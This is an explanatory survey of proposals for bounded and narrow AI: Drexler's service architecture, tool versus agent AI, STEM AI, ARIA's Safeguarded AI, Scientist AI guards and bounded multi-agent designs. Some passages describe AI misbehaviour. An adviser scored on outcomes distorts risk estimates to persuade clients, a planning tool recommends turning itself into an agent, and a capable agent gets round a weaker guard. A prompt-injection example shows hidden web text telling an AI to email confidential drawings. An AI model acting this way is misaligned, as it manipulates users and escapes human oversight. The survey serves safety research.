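# Bounded and narrow AI systems for engineering design, strategic planning and red-team testing: whether they can be kept narrow and replace general systems

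## What bounded and narrow AI systems are

A bounded or narrow AI system does a defined job within fixed limits on time, computing power, information or permitted actions. Some researchers propose such systems as an alternative to general AI agents, which choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. They worry about agents that would combine broad abilities with goals that have no natural end. They hope to get the valuable work of advanced AI, including new designs, plans and tests of other AI systems, from systems whose effects people can limit beforehand.

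### A job with an end

Take a small engineering job. A designer needs a load-bearing bracket to hold a pump against a wall, and hands the work to an AI system on these terms:

- Result: one output file with the shape of a bracket that carries the stated load, fits the stated bolt holes and weighs as little as possible.
- Time: six hours.
- Computing: 1,000 runs of a simulator that estimates the stresses in a candidate shape.
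- Connections: no network access.
- End: once the file is finished or the six hours are up, the process ends.

A bounded task is a job with a defined result and fixed limits on time and resources, after which the system stops. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes advanced AI in terms of such tasks, which it calls services. A system performs a service for a client, which may be a person or another program, and typically delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

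Each of those bounds prevents a different problem. Without a bounded result, the instruction might be "improve our products for six hours", which could mean nearly anything. Without bounded resources, the system may take over every computer it can reach to make the bracket another gram lighter. Without a time limit, it can keep searching for a lighter bracket indefinitely.

A bounded system is an AI system with a limit on at least one of four things: its information, computing, authority or affordances. Authority is what the system may decide without asking a person. Affordances are the actions and connections open to it, such as running code or network access. The definition doesn't restrict how broad the abilities of the underlying model can be.

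### Narrow ability, narrow task, limited permission

The bracket specification does not limit what the system can do. The word "narrow" can refer to ability, task or permission, and a system can be narrow in one of these respects and broad in another.

Narrow ability is a property of the model, the trained network that does the computing. A narrow model is competent in only one domain, while a general-purpose model is competent across many unrelated domains. Large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text, are the usual example of general-purpose models. The same model can summarise a contract, write a program and answer a chemistry question. Narrow ability is different from a narrow task, which is a property of the request, and from limited permission, which is a property of the setting in which the model runs, such as which files it can open and which programs it can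 call.

A large language model given the bracket job has a narrow task and, if the network block holds, limited permission. But its ability is not narrow, because the same model could search a program for security holes if asked.

Proposals for bounded AI differ over which of these properties they require. Drexler's standard example is a system that translates a text into another language and then stops. He would let it draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, since all of it improves translations, and he sees no reason why broad knowledge should by itself lead to strategic behaviour. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis in about early 2025, Mateusz instead wants systems that are strong in some abilities and weak in others. One of his examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for drug candidates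 and tests them. It has to understand the literature and design experiments, but it should be poor at modelling human psychology and at the kind of computer engineering that would let it copy itself elsewhere.

Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, instead classify AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence, meaning competence within a domain. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has high intelligence but little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower has autonomy but little generality or intelligence. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have autonomy and intelligence, but they judge the risk of it escaping human control negligible because its abilities would be limited to driving. They consider systems with all three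 traits the hardest to control.

The boundaries of a domain are partly a matter of convention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, lists AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to a variety of tasks, including predicting how proteins interact and designing ring-shaped peptides. Those tasks all lie within molecular biology, so AlphaFold 3 is still narrow under a definition that requires a general-purpose model to work across unrelated domains.

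### The model and the system around it

People usually use an AI model as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. Developers also add scaffolding, which is software that lets a model make plans, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. Enough scaffolding turns a language model that only answers questions into an agent.

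An AI system's effects depend on both the model and what is built around it. As Mateusz points out, the system's abilities may grow when a developer adds scaffolding and shrink when someone monitors the model's reasoning for unwanted behaviour. According to the essay, restrictions of this sort hold only if the model is too weak in the relevant respects to get round them, so the limits on a system may depend on limits in the model.

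The same division matters to anyone who has to argue that a system is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, a 2026 paper, separates control-based claims from intrinsic ones, which rest on the system being unable to do something or refusing to do it. Control-based claims rest on design choices around the system: it cannot reach the internet, can call only approved tools, cannot send commands to industrial equipment, or has no goals that outlast the session. The bracket job supports all four types of control-based claim if the simulator is the only tool and the file goes to a person.

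Inability differs from refusal, although the paper groups them together. A model that refuses to write malicious software may still be able to write it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Rephrasing is much less effective on a model that never acquired the skill.

### Tools and agents

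A system can also differ in what it does with its answer. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, drew the distinction in 2012, when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell and was explaining why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He thought that the Institute had simply assumed that advanced AI would be an agent. His alternative was a tool, and he described both as programs with two steps:

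| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given data set D | Report A to the user, with its likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that score well |
| Agent | Calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given data set D | Execute A |

Karnofsky's everyday example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from such a program, since neither the scoring step nor the display step instructs it to bring about a high value of P, the quantity being scored, in the world. The data set is also fixed. If more data would improve the answer, the tool can report that, and a person can decide whether to collect it.

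The scheme works only if a programmer can separate calculation from execution. Karnofsky observed that this was true of practically all software at the time and suspected that it was true of intelligence in general, though he was "not highly confident". Others have raised objections. Gwern, for example, notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people can misuse even a tool that stays safely confined.

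Tool AI, then, is a system that computes and reports options and leaves the action to a person. The bracket system is a tool as long as its file goes to the designer. If she connects the output to a milling machine that starts cutting at once, she has made an agent in Karnofsky's sense, and she has done it without touching the model or any of the limits on time and computing. (Even before that the line is a little blurred, because a system that picks its own next simulation is already taking a series of actions towards a goal, if only inside a simulator.)

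An agent can therefore be bounded. Drexler (2018) said in an earlier talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, that many of the services people want are agents, such as self-driving cars, and that these would pursue bounded tasks with bounded goals. A tool can also be unbounded. An example would be an adviser that only gives advice but runs indefinitely and draws on every data source it can reach.

### Why limits might make AI safer

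The simplest safety argument for narrow models is that they lack most of the skills that would make them dangerous. Drexler holds that a system optimised for short, bounded tasks need not preserve itself, gather resources or improve its own abilities, as a system with open-ended goals might, and that effort spent on these would make it worse at its job. Narrow systems should also be easier to check. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a 2026 paper that draws its lessons from policing, attributes much of the safety of narrow tools to the conditions under which people build them: a bounded task, defined data, measurable outputs and an existing literature on the subject. Mateusz also expects bounded systems to be easier to interrupt, because operators who know a limited domain well can notice trouble early.

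Not all of these arguments carry over to a general-purpose model with a bounded task. The argument from missing skills does not apply to a large language model designing a bracket. Drexler's argument about goals concerns systems that developers have optimised for the bounded task, and a language model got most of its training on something else. His argument may still apply, but someone has to show that it does. The argument from checking carries over best, since a simulator can test a bracket whatever kind of model proposed it. But checking requires a result that someone can measure, and plenty of important work has none.

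### Three hard cases

Engineering design, strategic planning and red-team testing put the proposal under strain because each of them rewards broad knowledge and foresight.

Engineering design means finding a form that meets a set of requirements. A bracket is one of the simplest things to design. An aircraft designer has to consider materials, heat, manufacture, cost and maintenance together, and a good one also anticipates failures that nobody thought to include in the requirements.

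Strategic planning means choosing a course of action over months or years while others react to it. In his 2018 talk, Drexler deliberately chose an uncomfortable example, the use of military force. An AI system would offer commanders a range of plans with different trade-offs between the effect on the opponent, civilian deaths and international opinion, and the commanders would choose. The task is bounded, and the system is a tool. But a system probably couldn't do the task well without a good grasp of politics and of how people respond to events, which is close to the knowledge that Mateusz would keep out of the drug laboratory.

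Red-team testing consists of authorised attempts to find the faults of a system, plan or model before others do. Casper and colleagues describe testers of AI systems as looking for inputs that cause harmful behaviour, using both automated and manual attacks, and sometimes missing vulnerabilities. A tester with a short list of known weaknesses will mostly find those weaknesses, so breadth helps here as well. Another difficulty is that skill at finding faults is also skill at attacking. Mateusz calls a domain high-risk when the abilities that bring the benefits are hard to separate from those that do the damage, and red-team testing seems to fit that description. Mateusz also rules out bounded AI for automating AI safety research as a whole, arguing that people understand the field too poorly to set reliable bounds, but allows it for subtasks whose results people can check.

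According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strongest AI systems are general-purpose: they pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, write working software and answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists do. Casper and colleagues write that frontier systems have become more autonomous, general and intelligent.

A narrow system has to compete with these, and often nobody has built one. Even the policing paper, which recommends narrow tools wherever they are viable, predicts that in many cases they will not be, because the training data is missing, the task is too new or development costs too much. The case for replacing general systems therefore depends on whether developers can keep a system from gaining general capability, either through training or through anything people later connect to it. It also depends on whether a narrow system can do safety-relevant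 work, such as finding flaws in a design, a plan or another AI system, well enough that nobody needs a general one.

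## Design proposals: how the work would be divided and limited

Most proposals for bounded AI exist only as written designs. A design can show that a job splits into steps, each with its own inputs, output and stopping point, so it doesn't need a single agent with an open-ended goal. But someone has to build and test the system to find out whether trained components will keep to their steps and whether the finished system will do the job as well as a general one.

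### The bracket job, step by step

Drexler offers a detailed design for engineering work. He accepts that a useful design system will fit the usual description of a dangerous agent, because it has to model the outside world, form plans and talk to people. His answer is to divide these activities among components with separate tasks. With a few invented figures, the pump bracket would pass through his architecture like this:

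1. The designer describes the job in ordinary language, perhaps with a sketch or a mention of an earlier bracket. A conversational component turns this into an informal description: a wall bracket with four existing bolt holes, for a 40-kilogram pump that vibrates.
2. Another component translates the description into a formal specification. The bracket must carry 800 newtons, about twice the weight of the pump. The holes have exact coordinates, the stress must stay below a limit for aluminium, and among the shapes that pass, lighter is better. The designer can correct the specification, and it may go back and forth several times.
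3. A generate-and-test loop searches for shapes. One component proposes a candidate, the simulator estimates its stresses, and a scoring program records its weight and any constraint it breaks. The scores guide the next candidates until the system has used its 1,000 runs.
4. The system stores good shapes in a shared library, in an abstract form that other jobs can use. When somebody needs a bracket for a heavier pump, the search can start from a ribbed plate that worked before.
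5. Screening programs look for faults in the best candidates and compare them with competing designs.
6. The designer chooses one. Reports of how the bracket holds up in use then help developers improve the next version of the system.

Drexler points out that human engineering organisations divide their work in much the same way. A single general agent would have to go through the same steps, but out of sight, so he doesn't think the divided system is more complicated. He expects real systems to split the work further, since designing a computer chip takes different methods from designing an aircraft frame.

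His safety argument is based on the components' tasks, none of which includes improving the component's own structure or bringing about a preferred state of the world. The component that proposes shapes scores well by finding light, strong ones, and developers who select for performance would tend to discard it if it spent effort on anything else. This prediction about training cannot be confirmed from the diagram.

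Drexler's architecture also needs models that predict what people will approve or disapprove of, and these cannot be narrow because they require broad knowledge of people and how they use things. Without them, a system that followed only the written specification might produce a bracket with razor-sharp edges or no room for a spanner. The approval models would add standard features by default, drop options with bad side effects and prompt the designer for details she forgot to mention. They can still miss something. If the designer overlooks salt air and the approval model doesn't flag it, a bracket for a coastal pumping station can pass every simulated test and then corrode.

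The designer does not have to look at all 1,000 candidates. In discussing the automation of AI research, Drexler separates three ways people can be involved: taking part in the working loop, guiding it by setting objectives and assessing results, and monitoring it for signs of trouble. Only taking part slows the loop down. The same distinction fits the bracket job, where the designer guides the search through the specification and the final choice, and someone else could monitor how much computing it uses.

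### Options instead of decisions

Strategic planning looks harder to divide because its value seems to lie in the decision itself. Drexler replies that a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A company board can ask for several plans and pick one, as the commanders do in his military example.

Drexler doesn't extend this to every decision. A defensive missile has to launch before anyone could read a list of options, and a high-frequency trading firm that waits for human approval may lose money. He calls such decisions tactical and expects competition to push them towards machines. Strategic decisions usually allow more time. American planners have revised US nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for a very fast counterstrike. People can likewise approve in advance a plan for how machines should respond to sudden events. If a surprise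 did call for a new strategy at once, a decision-maker could still scan the options and choose by instinct.

Asking for options also spares people from having to put everything they care about on one scale. Suppose that a city wants flood defences and the system finds three plans:

- Plan X costs £200 million and takes six years.
- Plan Y costs £300 million and takes four years.
- Plan Z costs £300 million and takes six years.

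The system can drop Z, because X is cheaper and just as fast. X and Y are both Pareto-optimal, meaning no other plan on the list is better in one respect without being worse in another. The choice between them depends on how much the city would pay to be safe two years sooner, which is information the system doesn't need.

The argument shows that people can keep the decision, but whether they will depends on their incentives. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to hold on to their authority unless more powerful people remove them, because giving it up brings them growing risks for shrinking benefits. That seems reasonable for a city council with months to think. Someone who chooses by gut feeling from a list of plans written by the system has less control, because the system has already determined which plans appear and how attractive each one looks. Much then depends on what developers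 reward the system for.

### Advice that gains nothing from persuasion

Drexler compares two ways of scoring an AI adviser. The difference is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that the adviser has found two plans for a client:

- Plan A is worth 10 to the client if she adopts it, but she dislikes it and there is only a 50% chance that she will.
- Plan B is worth 6, and she is sure to adopt it.

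A plan that she rejects is worth nothing.

Developers might score the adviser on results, meaning what the client ends up with. The expected score is then the chance of adoption multiplied by the value, which gives 5 for A and 6 for B, so the adviser recommends B. But it can score higher by pressing A on the client. If it raises A's chance of adoption above 60%, perhaps by playing down the risks, A beats B, and at 90% A scores 9. Drexler warns that an adviser built this way can be expected to distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks, because clients are fallible and distortion is an effective way to persuade them.

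Developers could instead score each plan by its value if the client adopts it. A now scores 10 and B scores 6, however likely she is to accept either. The adviser recommends A, and a more persuasive pitch doesn't raise the score.

| | Value if adopted | Chance of adoption | Scored on results | Scored on value given adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 50% | 5 | 10 |
| Plan B | 6 | 100% | 6 | 6 |
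| Plan A, pressed on the client | 10 | 90% | 9 | 10 |

If *p* is the chance of adoption and *v* is the value if adopted, the results score is *p* × *v*, which the adviser can raise by raising *p*. The other score is *v* alone.

Scoring plans by their value if adopted can leave the client worse off. A client who hears only about plan A gets 5 on average, when she would have got 6 from plan B. Showing her both plans mostly solves this, since she can choose B if she can't or won't adopt A.

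The rule is also hard to apply, because nobody observes how a rejected plan would have turned out. Developers therefore need a simulator or a judge to estimate *v*, and a human judge can be persuaded too. Scoring only the plans that clients adopt would still reward persuasion. Suppose that half of all companies have cash in reserve, and that plan A is worth 14 to a company with cash and 6 to one without. Its average value is 10. An adviser that words its advice so that only the companies with cash adopt the plan will average 14 without having improved it. To remove this reward for persuasion, the score must also cover clients who would have rejected the plan.

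Drexler's rule removes one reason to manipulate people, but even a well-designed score doesn't guarantee good advice. A plan can meet its stated objective in a way that nobody wanted, and Drexler says that avoiding this depends on the quality of the options and their assessment.

Drexler also sees how competition could bring that reason back. If companies compete to sell AI advice and measure success by demand, the most appealing adviser wins. One that honestly values plan A at 10 may lose customers to one that promises 15. This can happen even if no developer rewards manipulation, because customers choose which adviser to use. He compares the result to news stories that maximise attention and are often false. The design can set how an adviser is scored, but it can't control the market for advice.

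### After large language models

Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. In 2023 he reviewed the report to see which parts had held up.

Drexler had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, language models used a single general technology to handle translation, summaries, medical questions and programming. Developers then adapted these models to particular tasks by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen set of data, or just by giving them instructions. Drexler concluded that generality makes specialisation easier.

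He also partly conceded his argument about complexity. In 2019 he had argued that a single general agent would be unattractive to build because it would have to contain all the machinery of many separate services. Language models showed how one system could have very broad abilities, and he wrote that this undercut his argument significantly, though not decisively. General agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought, and he considered it likely that people would develop them, though he still saw little extra value in them. He did not find language models reassuring either, because a model that can play many human characters can also play a malicious one.

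He kept the idea that a broad model can fill a focused role, and he described its task focus as flawed but bounded. His review left out the chapters on design and strategic planning. On advice, he observed that the situations he had analysed had not yet arisen and added that several independent advisers might be useful.

So the architecture for the bracket stays the same, but general-purpose models may now fill most of the roles in it. Since these models are not narrow, the limits have to come from the task each one is given and from what it is allowed to see and do.

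### Leaving out subjects and skills

Some researchers would limit what the model itself learns. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes STEM AI, a system that would work only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics and never model people. Hubinger argues that a model that learns to represent agents, such as people, is more likely to become an agent itself.

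STEM AI could do the generate-and-test step of the bracket job very well. It could not talk with the designer or guess what she forgot to mention, because both require a model of her. It would be little use for strategic planning, where the other side consists of people. It also could not help with alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Hubinger notes that his other ten proposals don't have this drawback.

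He still thinks the benefits could be enormous. Advances in protein folding or nanotechnology might be worth more than anything other forms of advanced AI could offer, in which case a system confined to science would be an acceptable substitute. But he worries that the new technology could then make it much easier to build powerful general AI without making people any better at controlling it.

Hubinger describes another narrow design, in which people rate an agent's behaviour within one domain. A second model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent trains on those predictions. Developers also train the agent to halt in situations too unlike its training. For example, an agent trained to design metal brackets would stop when asked for a carbon-fibre one, if it detected the difference. Hubinger thinks this approach can compete only if general systems prove impractical or economically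 unnecessary. He refers readers to Drexler for a fuller discussion of that question.

Mateusz works at a finer grain, skill by skill. For each system he lists capabilities it must have and capabilities it must lack, as he did for the drug laboratory. His other examples include these:

| System | Must be able to | Must be unable to |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant built into a computer's operating system | Do general computer work | Get round its security measures or copy itself elsewhere |
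| Software agent | Write and test software | Copy itself elsewhere, improve itself or plant deliberate weaknesses in code |
| Guide for a surgical robot | Make plans that people can follow and that respect constraints | Understand the simulated patient well enough to cheat the simulation |

The software agent poses the same problem as red-team testing. It is hard to see how a developer could remove the model's ability to sabotage software while keeping its ability to repair it. Mateusz counts software for life-critical systems among his high-risk domains and adds safeguards from outside the model, such as formal guarantees or very extensive testing. The surgical system would rehearse its movements on a digital copy of the patient and hand over to a human surgeon when both the stakes and the uncertainty are high.

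He also asks how far a system's effects could spread and how easily people could interrupt them, both inside and outside its domain. The weaker the limit on its effects, the more confident people need to be that they can stop it in time.

As evidence that an AI can be strong in some skills and weak in others, Mateusz cites the uneven abilities of language models in early 2025. OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses properly. However, developers did not choose this gap, and nobody needed to remove that skill. Mateusz says he does not know how long such gaps will last. He also leaves open whether any system can be strong enough to deliver the main benefits of superintelligence but too weak to cause a catastrophe.

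### Keeping the reasoning familiar

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by the AI company Conjecture, proposes limiting how a system reaches its answers. Conjecture wanted to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs" (artificial general intelligences). In a passage that Mateusz quotes, the company calls for systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

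This approach is attractive because people have long experience of how other people think. If an AI system designed brackets as a human engineer does, with recognisable intermediate steps, an engineer could follow its reasoning and might guess where it would go wrong. She would find both much harder with an opaque network that produced equally good brackets.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* describes building AI from components, with language models trained for specific, predictable tasks and used sparingly. This is fairly close to Drexler's architecture but adds requirements for how each part works.

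*Cognitive Emulation* withheld most technical details because other developers were racing to build powerful general systems, so the proposal is difficult to judge further. *A response to Conjecture’s CoEm proposal* objects that outsiders would have to take any safety properties on trust, much as they do with existing opaque models. It adds that news of a successful new architecture might prompt others to copy it without the same caution. Publishing the details would address the objection about trust but make copying easier.

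### Requiring a proof

A simulator can test a bracket under a thousand different loads, but a mathematical proof can cover every load in a range. Guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals from 2024, would require proofs of this kind for AI systems. According to the abstract that Mateusz quotes, it has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
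- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the bracket, the world model would be the equations that connect shape and load to stress. The specification might require the stress to stay below a limit for every load up to 800 newtons. The proof would be only as good as the equations. If they leave out corrosion, the bracket could still fail in salt air even though the proof is correct.

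The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a version of this idea, the Safeguarded AI programme. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan of May 2026, that the original aim in early 2024 was for AI to do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers" that check its outputs. ARIA set aside £18 million to adapt machine learning models to the purpose. On the applications side, nine research teams worked on methods for giving quantitative safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

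In November 2025 ARIA dropped the specialised AI and moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, every leading general model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general models would soon gain, by default, many of the skills the programme needed, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. He would more likely than not have turned down all the applicants.

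ARIA made further changes to the programme in 2026. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. The round had depended on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which ARIA now regards as false. The first-round projects are continuing, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. Another £22 million goes to eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. The programme should finish at the end of 2027.

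ARIA had set aside money for specialised AI, but changed course after deciding that general models would make it unnecessary. This decision bears directly on whether narrow systems can replace general ones, but it was a forecast rather than an experiment, and it concerned only skill at modelling and proof, which is part of what narrow systems might do. ARIA also kept a different kind of limit, a small, trusted checker that decides whether a proof is valid. This allows the AI agents that write a program and its proof to be as broad as anyone likes.

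As practical evidence for proofs of ordinary software, Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, in which verified components withstood sustained red-team attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The effort of writing proofs has historically risen steeply with the size of the system, and she hopes that AI will change this. But as proof-writing becomes automatic, trust depends more on the specification and its assumptions, which people still have to check carefully themselves.

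### A narrow agent with a broad guard

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI system needs three properties to pose the dangers they describe: intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. They conclude that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control.

A narrow agent has limited intelligence outside its field. Developers can train it on limited data for one task, or use distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Bengio and colleagues would also restrict the agent's actions and let it plan only a short way ahead. They don't think these measures eliminate the risk, even for narrow systems, and they propose a separate AI as a guard.

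The guard is a "Scientist AI", a system that only estimates probabilities. One part generates theories that could explain the available observations. The other takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true, giving more weight to theories that fit the evidence. For example, before an agent that designs brackets can start the milling machine, the guard estimates the probability that this will cause harm. If the estimate exceeds a limit that people have set, the machine stays off.

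Bengio and colleagues require the guard to be at least as capable as the agent it watches, since a more capable agent might get around it. A guard may easily match a narrow bracket designer, but it also has to foresee effects on workers, machinery and anyone standing under the pump, which are well outside the designer's domain. The more varied the possible harms, the broader the guard's knowledge has to be. Narrow agents guarded this way would reduce the number of general agents in use, but people would still need a very knowledgeable system as the guard.

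That knowledge is supposed to be safe because the system has no goals. Each question has one correct probability, given the theories and the evidence, so a perfectly trained Scientist AI has no freedom to choose an answer that would steer events. A real network only approximates the correct probability, and Bengio and colleagues treat the resulting errors as an important part of the research still to do. They also point out that a user could turn the system into an agent without changing it, using a simple program that repeatedly queries it for what an agent would do next to reach some goal and then carries out each answer. They suggest using the Scientist AI itself to screen such questions and answers, but add that technical measures alone will not be enough.

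Their paper is a research plan. In the short term, they would fine-tune an existing frontier model to act as a guard. The stronger guarantees would apply to a later system, trained from scratch with a different objective.

### Splitting up dangerous combinations

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) proposes building larger systems out of many bounded agents and limiting the connections between them. Many harms need several abilities at once, so the aim is to keep those abilities apart.

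The bracket system becomes riskier, for example, once it can read confidential drawings, browse suppliers' websites and send emails asking for prices. A supplier's page could contain hidden text that tells any AI system reading it to email the drawings to a stranger. Security researchers call this trick prompt injection, and it can work if a single language model does all three jobs. Hyland and colleagues would divide them:

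- One component reads the drawings and passes on only the bolt sizes.
- Another browses the web in an isolated environment.
- A third sends emails, but only with content that a checking component has approved.

The hidden text can still mislead the browsing component, but that component has no drawings and no way to send them. The attack also has to get past the checker, where people can record and block messages.

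Hyland and colleagues consider a narrow checker unsafe if its communication is unrestricted, but think a powerful planner may be acceptable if it cannot act on its plans. The system's safety then depends mostly on what each component is permitted to do and communicate, and this approach works with general-purpose models as well as narrow ones.

They still see a use for specialised components. A general model would first work out how to do a job, and developers would then store the procedure in a smaller model, a program or a set of written instructions. This smaller component could replace the general model for routine work such as designing brackets, and the general model would no longer need authority over the process. People would keep the general model for new problems.

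Dividing a system also makes each part easier to check. A component can have a contract, such as "given a valid specification, return a shape that satisfies it", which is much simpler to test than everything a general model might do. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole, and that a system can reassemble a dangerous capability through delegation. An extra checker also doesn't help much if it misses the same errors as the component it checks. For example, a language model that writes a specification and then reviews it may overlook corrosion both times.

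### What people have built

Each proposal keeps broad ability somewhere, but in different places. None includes a direct test of a complete bounded system against a general one on the same work. Hyland and colleagues list that comparison, with matched tasks, budgets and tolerance for risk, among their open problems.

| Proposal | What it limits | Where broad ability remains | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
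| Drexler's design services | The task of each component | Conversation and models of human approval | An architecture on paper, similar to how human engineering teams work |
| Hubinger's STEM AI | Subject matter, with no modelling of people | Across science and engineering | A proposal; protein-folding programs are an early step |
| Conjecture's cognitive emulation | The way the system reasons | Language models, used sparingly | An outline, with most technical details withheld |
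| Guaranteed safe AI and the programme of ARIA | Which outputs may go into use | The AI agents that write programs and proofs | Verified conventional software; AI-assisted proof projects under way |
| Narrow agents with a Scientist AI, from Bengio and colleagues | The agent's knowledge, actions and planning horizon | The guard | Narrow agents, such as driving systems; the guard is a research plan |
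| Mateusz's Bounded AI | Particular skills, plus effects outside the domain | Within the chosen domain | AlphaFold as an existing example; no purpose-built system |
| Bounded multi-agent systems, from Hyland and colleagues | Information, computing, authority and affordances of each component | The system as a whole, and the general model that works out new procedures | A position paper |

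## Theoretical arguments on whether boundedness can last

Five theoretical arguments give reasons to think that a developer's limits on an AI system may not survive competition or may not restrict much in the first place. All five have serious replies, and each depends on at least one testable premise.

### Why tools might lose to agents

Gwern argues that a world of tool AI is unstable because agents are both more useful than tools and better at learning. The argument about usefulness runs as follows:

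1. People want results, and they want advice only as a means to results.
2. A person who has to approve every action slows the work down and, as the AI improves, corrects fewer errors than she introduces.
3. Competitors who remove that person will outperform those who keep her.
4. Agents will therefore replace tools, unless the agents are considerably worse at the job.

The delay follows a rule from computing called Amdahl's law. Suppose designing a bracket takes six hours of computing and two hours of the designer's time. Even if the computing became instant, the job would still take two hours, so improving the AI could make it at most four times faster unless the designer's two hours were also cut. In general, if people account for a share *h* of the total time, the greatest possible speed-up without reducing their time is 1/*h*.

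Gwern illustrates the point about errors with "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By around 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

Gwern also argues that an agent should be better than a tool even at working things out, the task the tool is built for, because the agent can choose what to learn from. Suppose engineers know only that a bracket fails at some load below 1,024 newtons, and they want to find that load to the nearest newton. With a fixed set of evenly spaced tests, they need about a thousand. A system that chooses each test after seeing the last result can try 512 newtons, then 256 or 768, and finish after ten tests. In general, reaching a precision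 of *ε* takes roughly 1/*ε* tests with the fixed method and roughly log₂(1/*ε*) with the adaptive one.

Gwern's own example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict moves in a database of human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent can never be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act, in which case it is a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

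The learning argument is stronger against tools than against bounded systems. AlphaGo chose its own moves, but only on a simulated board, and it never became competent at anything besides Go. A system that designs brackets gets the same kind of advantage if it chooses its own simulations within a fixed budget. But no simulator reliably reproduces a war or an election, so a strategic planning system may have to act in the world to get its data.

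A defender of tools can also reply that agents owe most of their intelligence to something that isn't an agent. Developers first train a large language model to predict text from a fixed collection, and in models of around 2023 this stage took nearly all of the computing. A small amount of further training then turned the predictor into a useful assistant. If so, tools and agents will specialise instead of competing, with a large predictor doing the intellectual work and a light layer of agency added where people need it. (The balance has probably shifted since, as developers have put more computing into reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions.)

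The reply is a good reason to think that tools can be very capable, but a weaker reason to think that they will stay tools, because a light layer is easy to add.

Researchers can measure the size of the agent's advantage by giving the same jobs to an agent and to a person with a tool, then comparing time, cost and errors. But Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, so even a large advantage wouldn't guarantee that people end up using them. How much the advantage is worth in money is a separate economic question.

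### A planner that recommends itself

Competition isn't the only way for a tool to become an agent. Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, argues that the tool's own advice could lead there:

1. A planning tool looks for the plan that makes the best use of the resources its user controls.
2. The tool is itself one of those resources, and an unusually capable one.
3. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

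The planning system might recommend that the city that wants flood defences connect it to the sluice gates, because the gates work better if something adjusts them minute by minute and the system may be the best thing available for the job. This advice might be honest and even good. Armstrong adds that the plan need not be so explicit. It could involve copying the system's software into another system, or leave the city so dependent on regular advice that the planning system in effect makes the decisions.

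In the discussion below Armstrong's post, one reader objected that a tool told to do a finite job "and stop" would not create an agent, since an agent would keep running. Another participant replied that stopping the calculation does not limit what the plan contains. The flood planner, for example, can shut down as soon as it prints its recommendation about the gates, whatever it recommends.

A better reply is to include the limit in the criteria for a good plan. Drexler observes that conventional engineering objectives already include bounds on purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. This completely solves the problem for the bracket, because every candidate is a shape rather than an instruction to connect the system to something.

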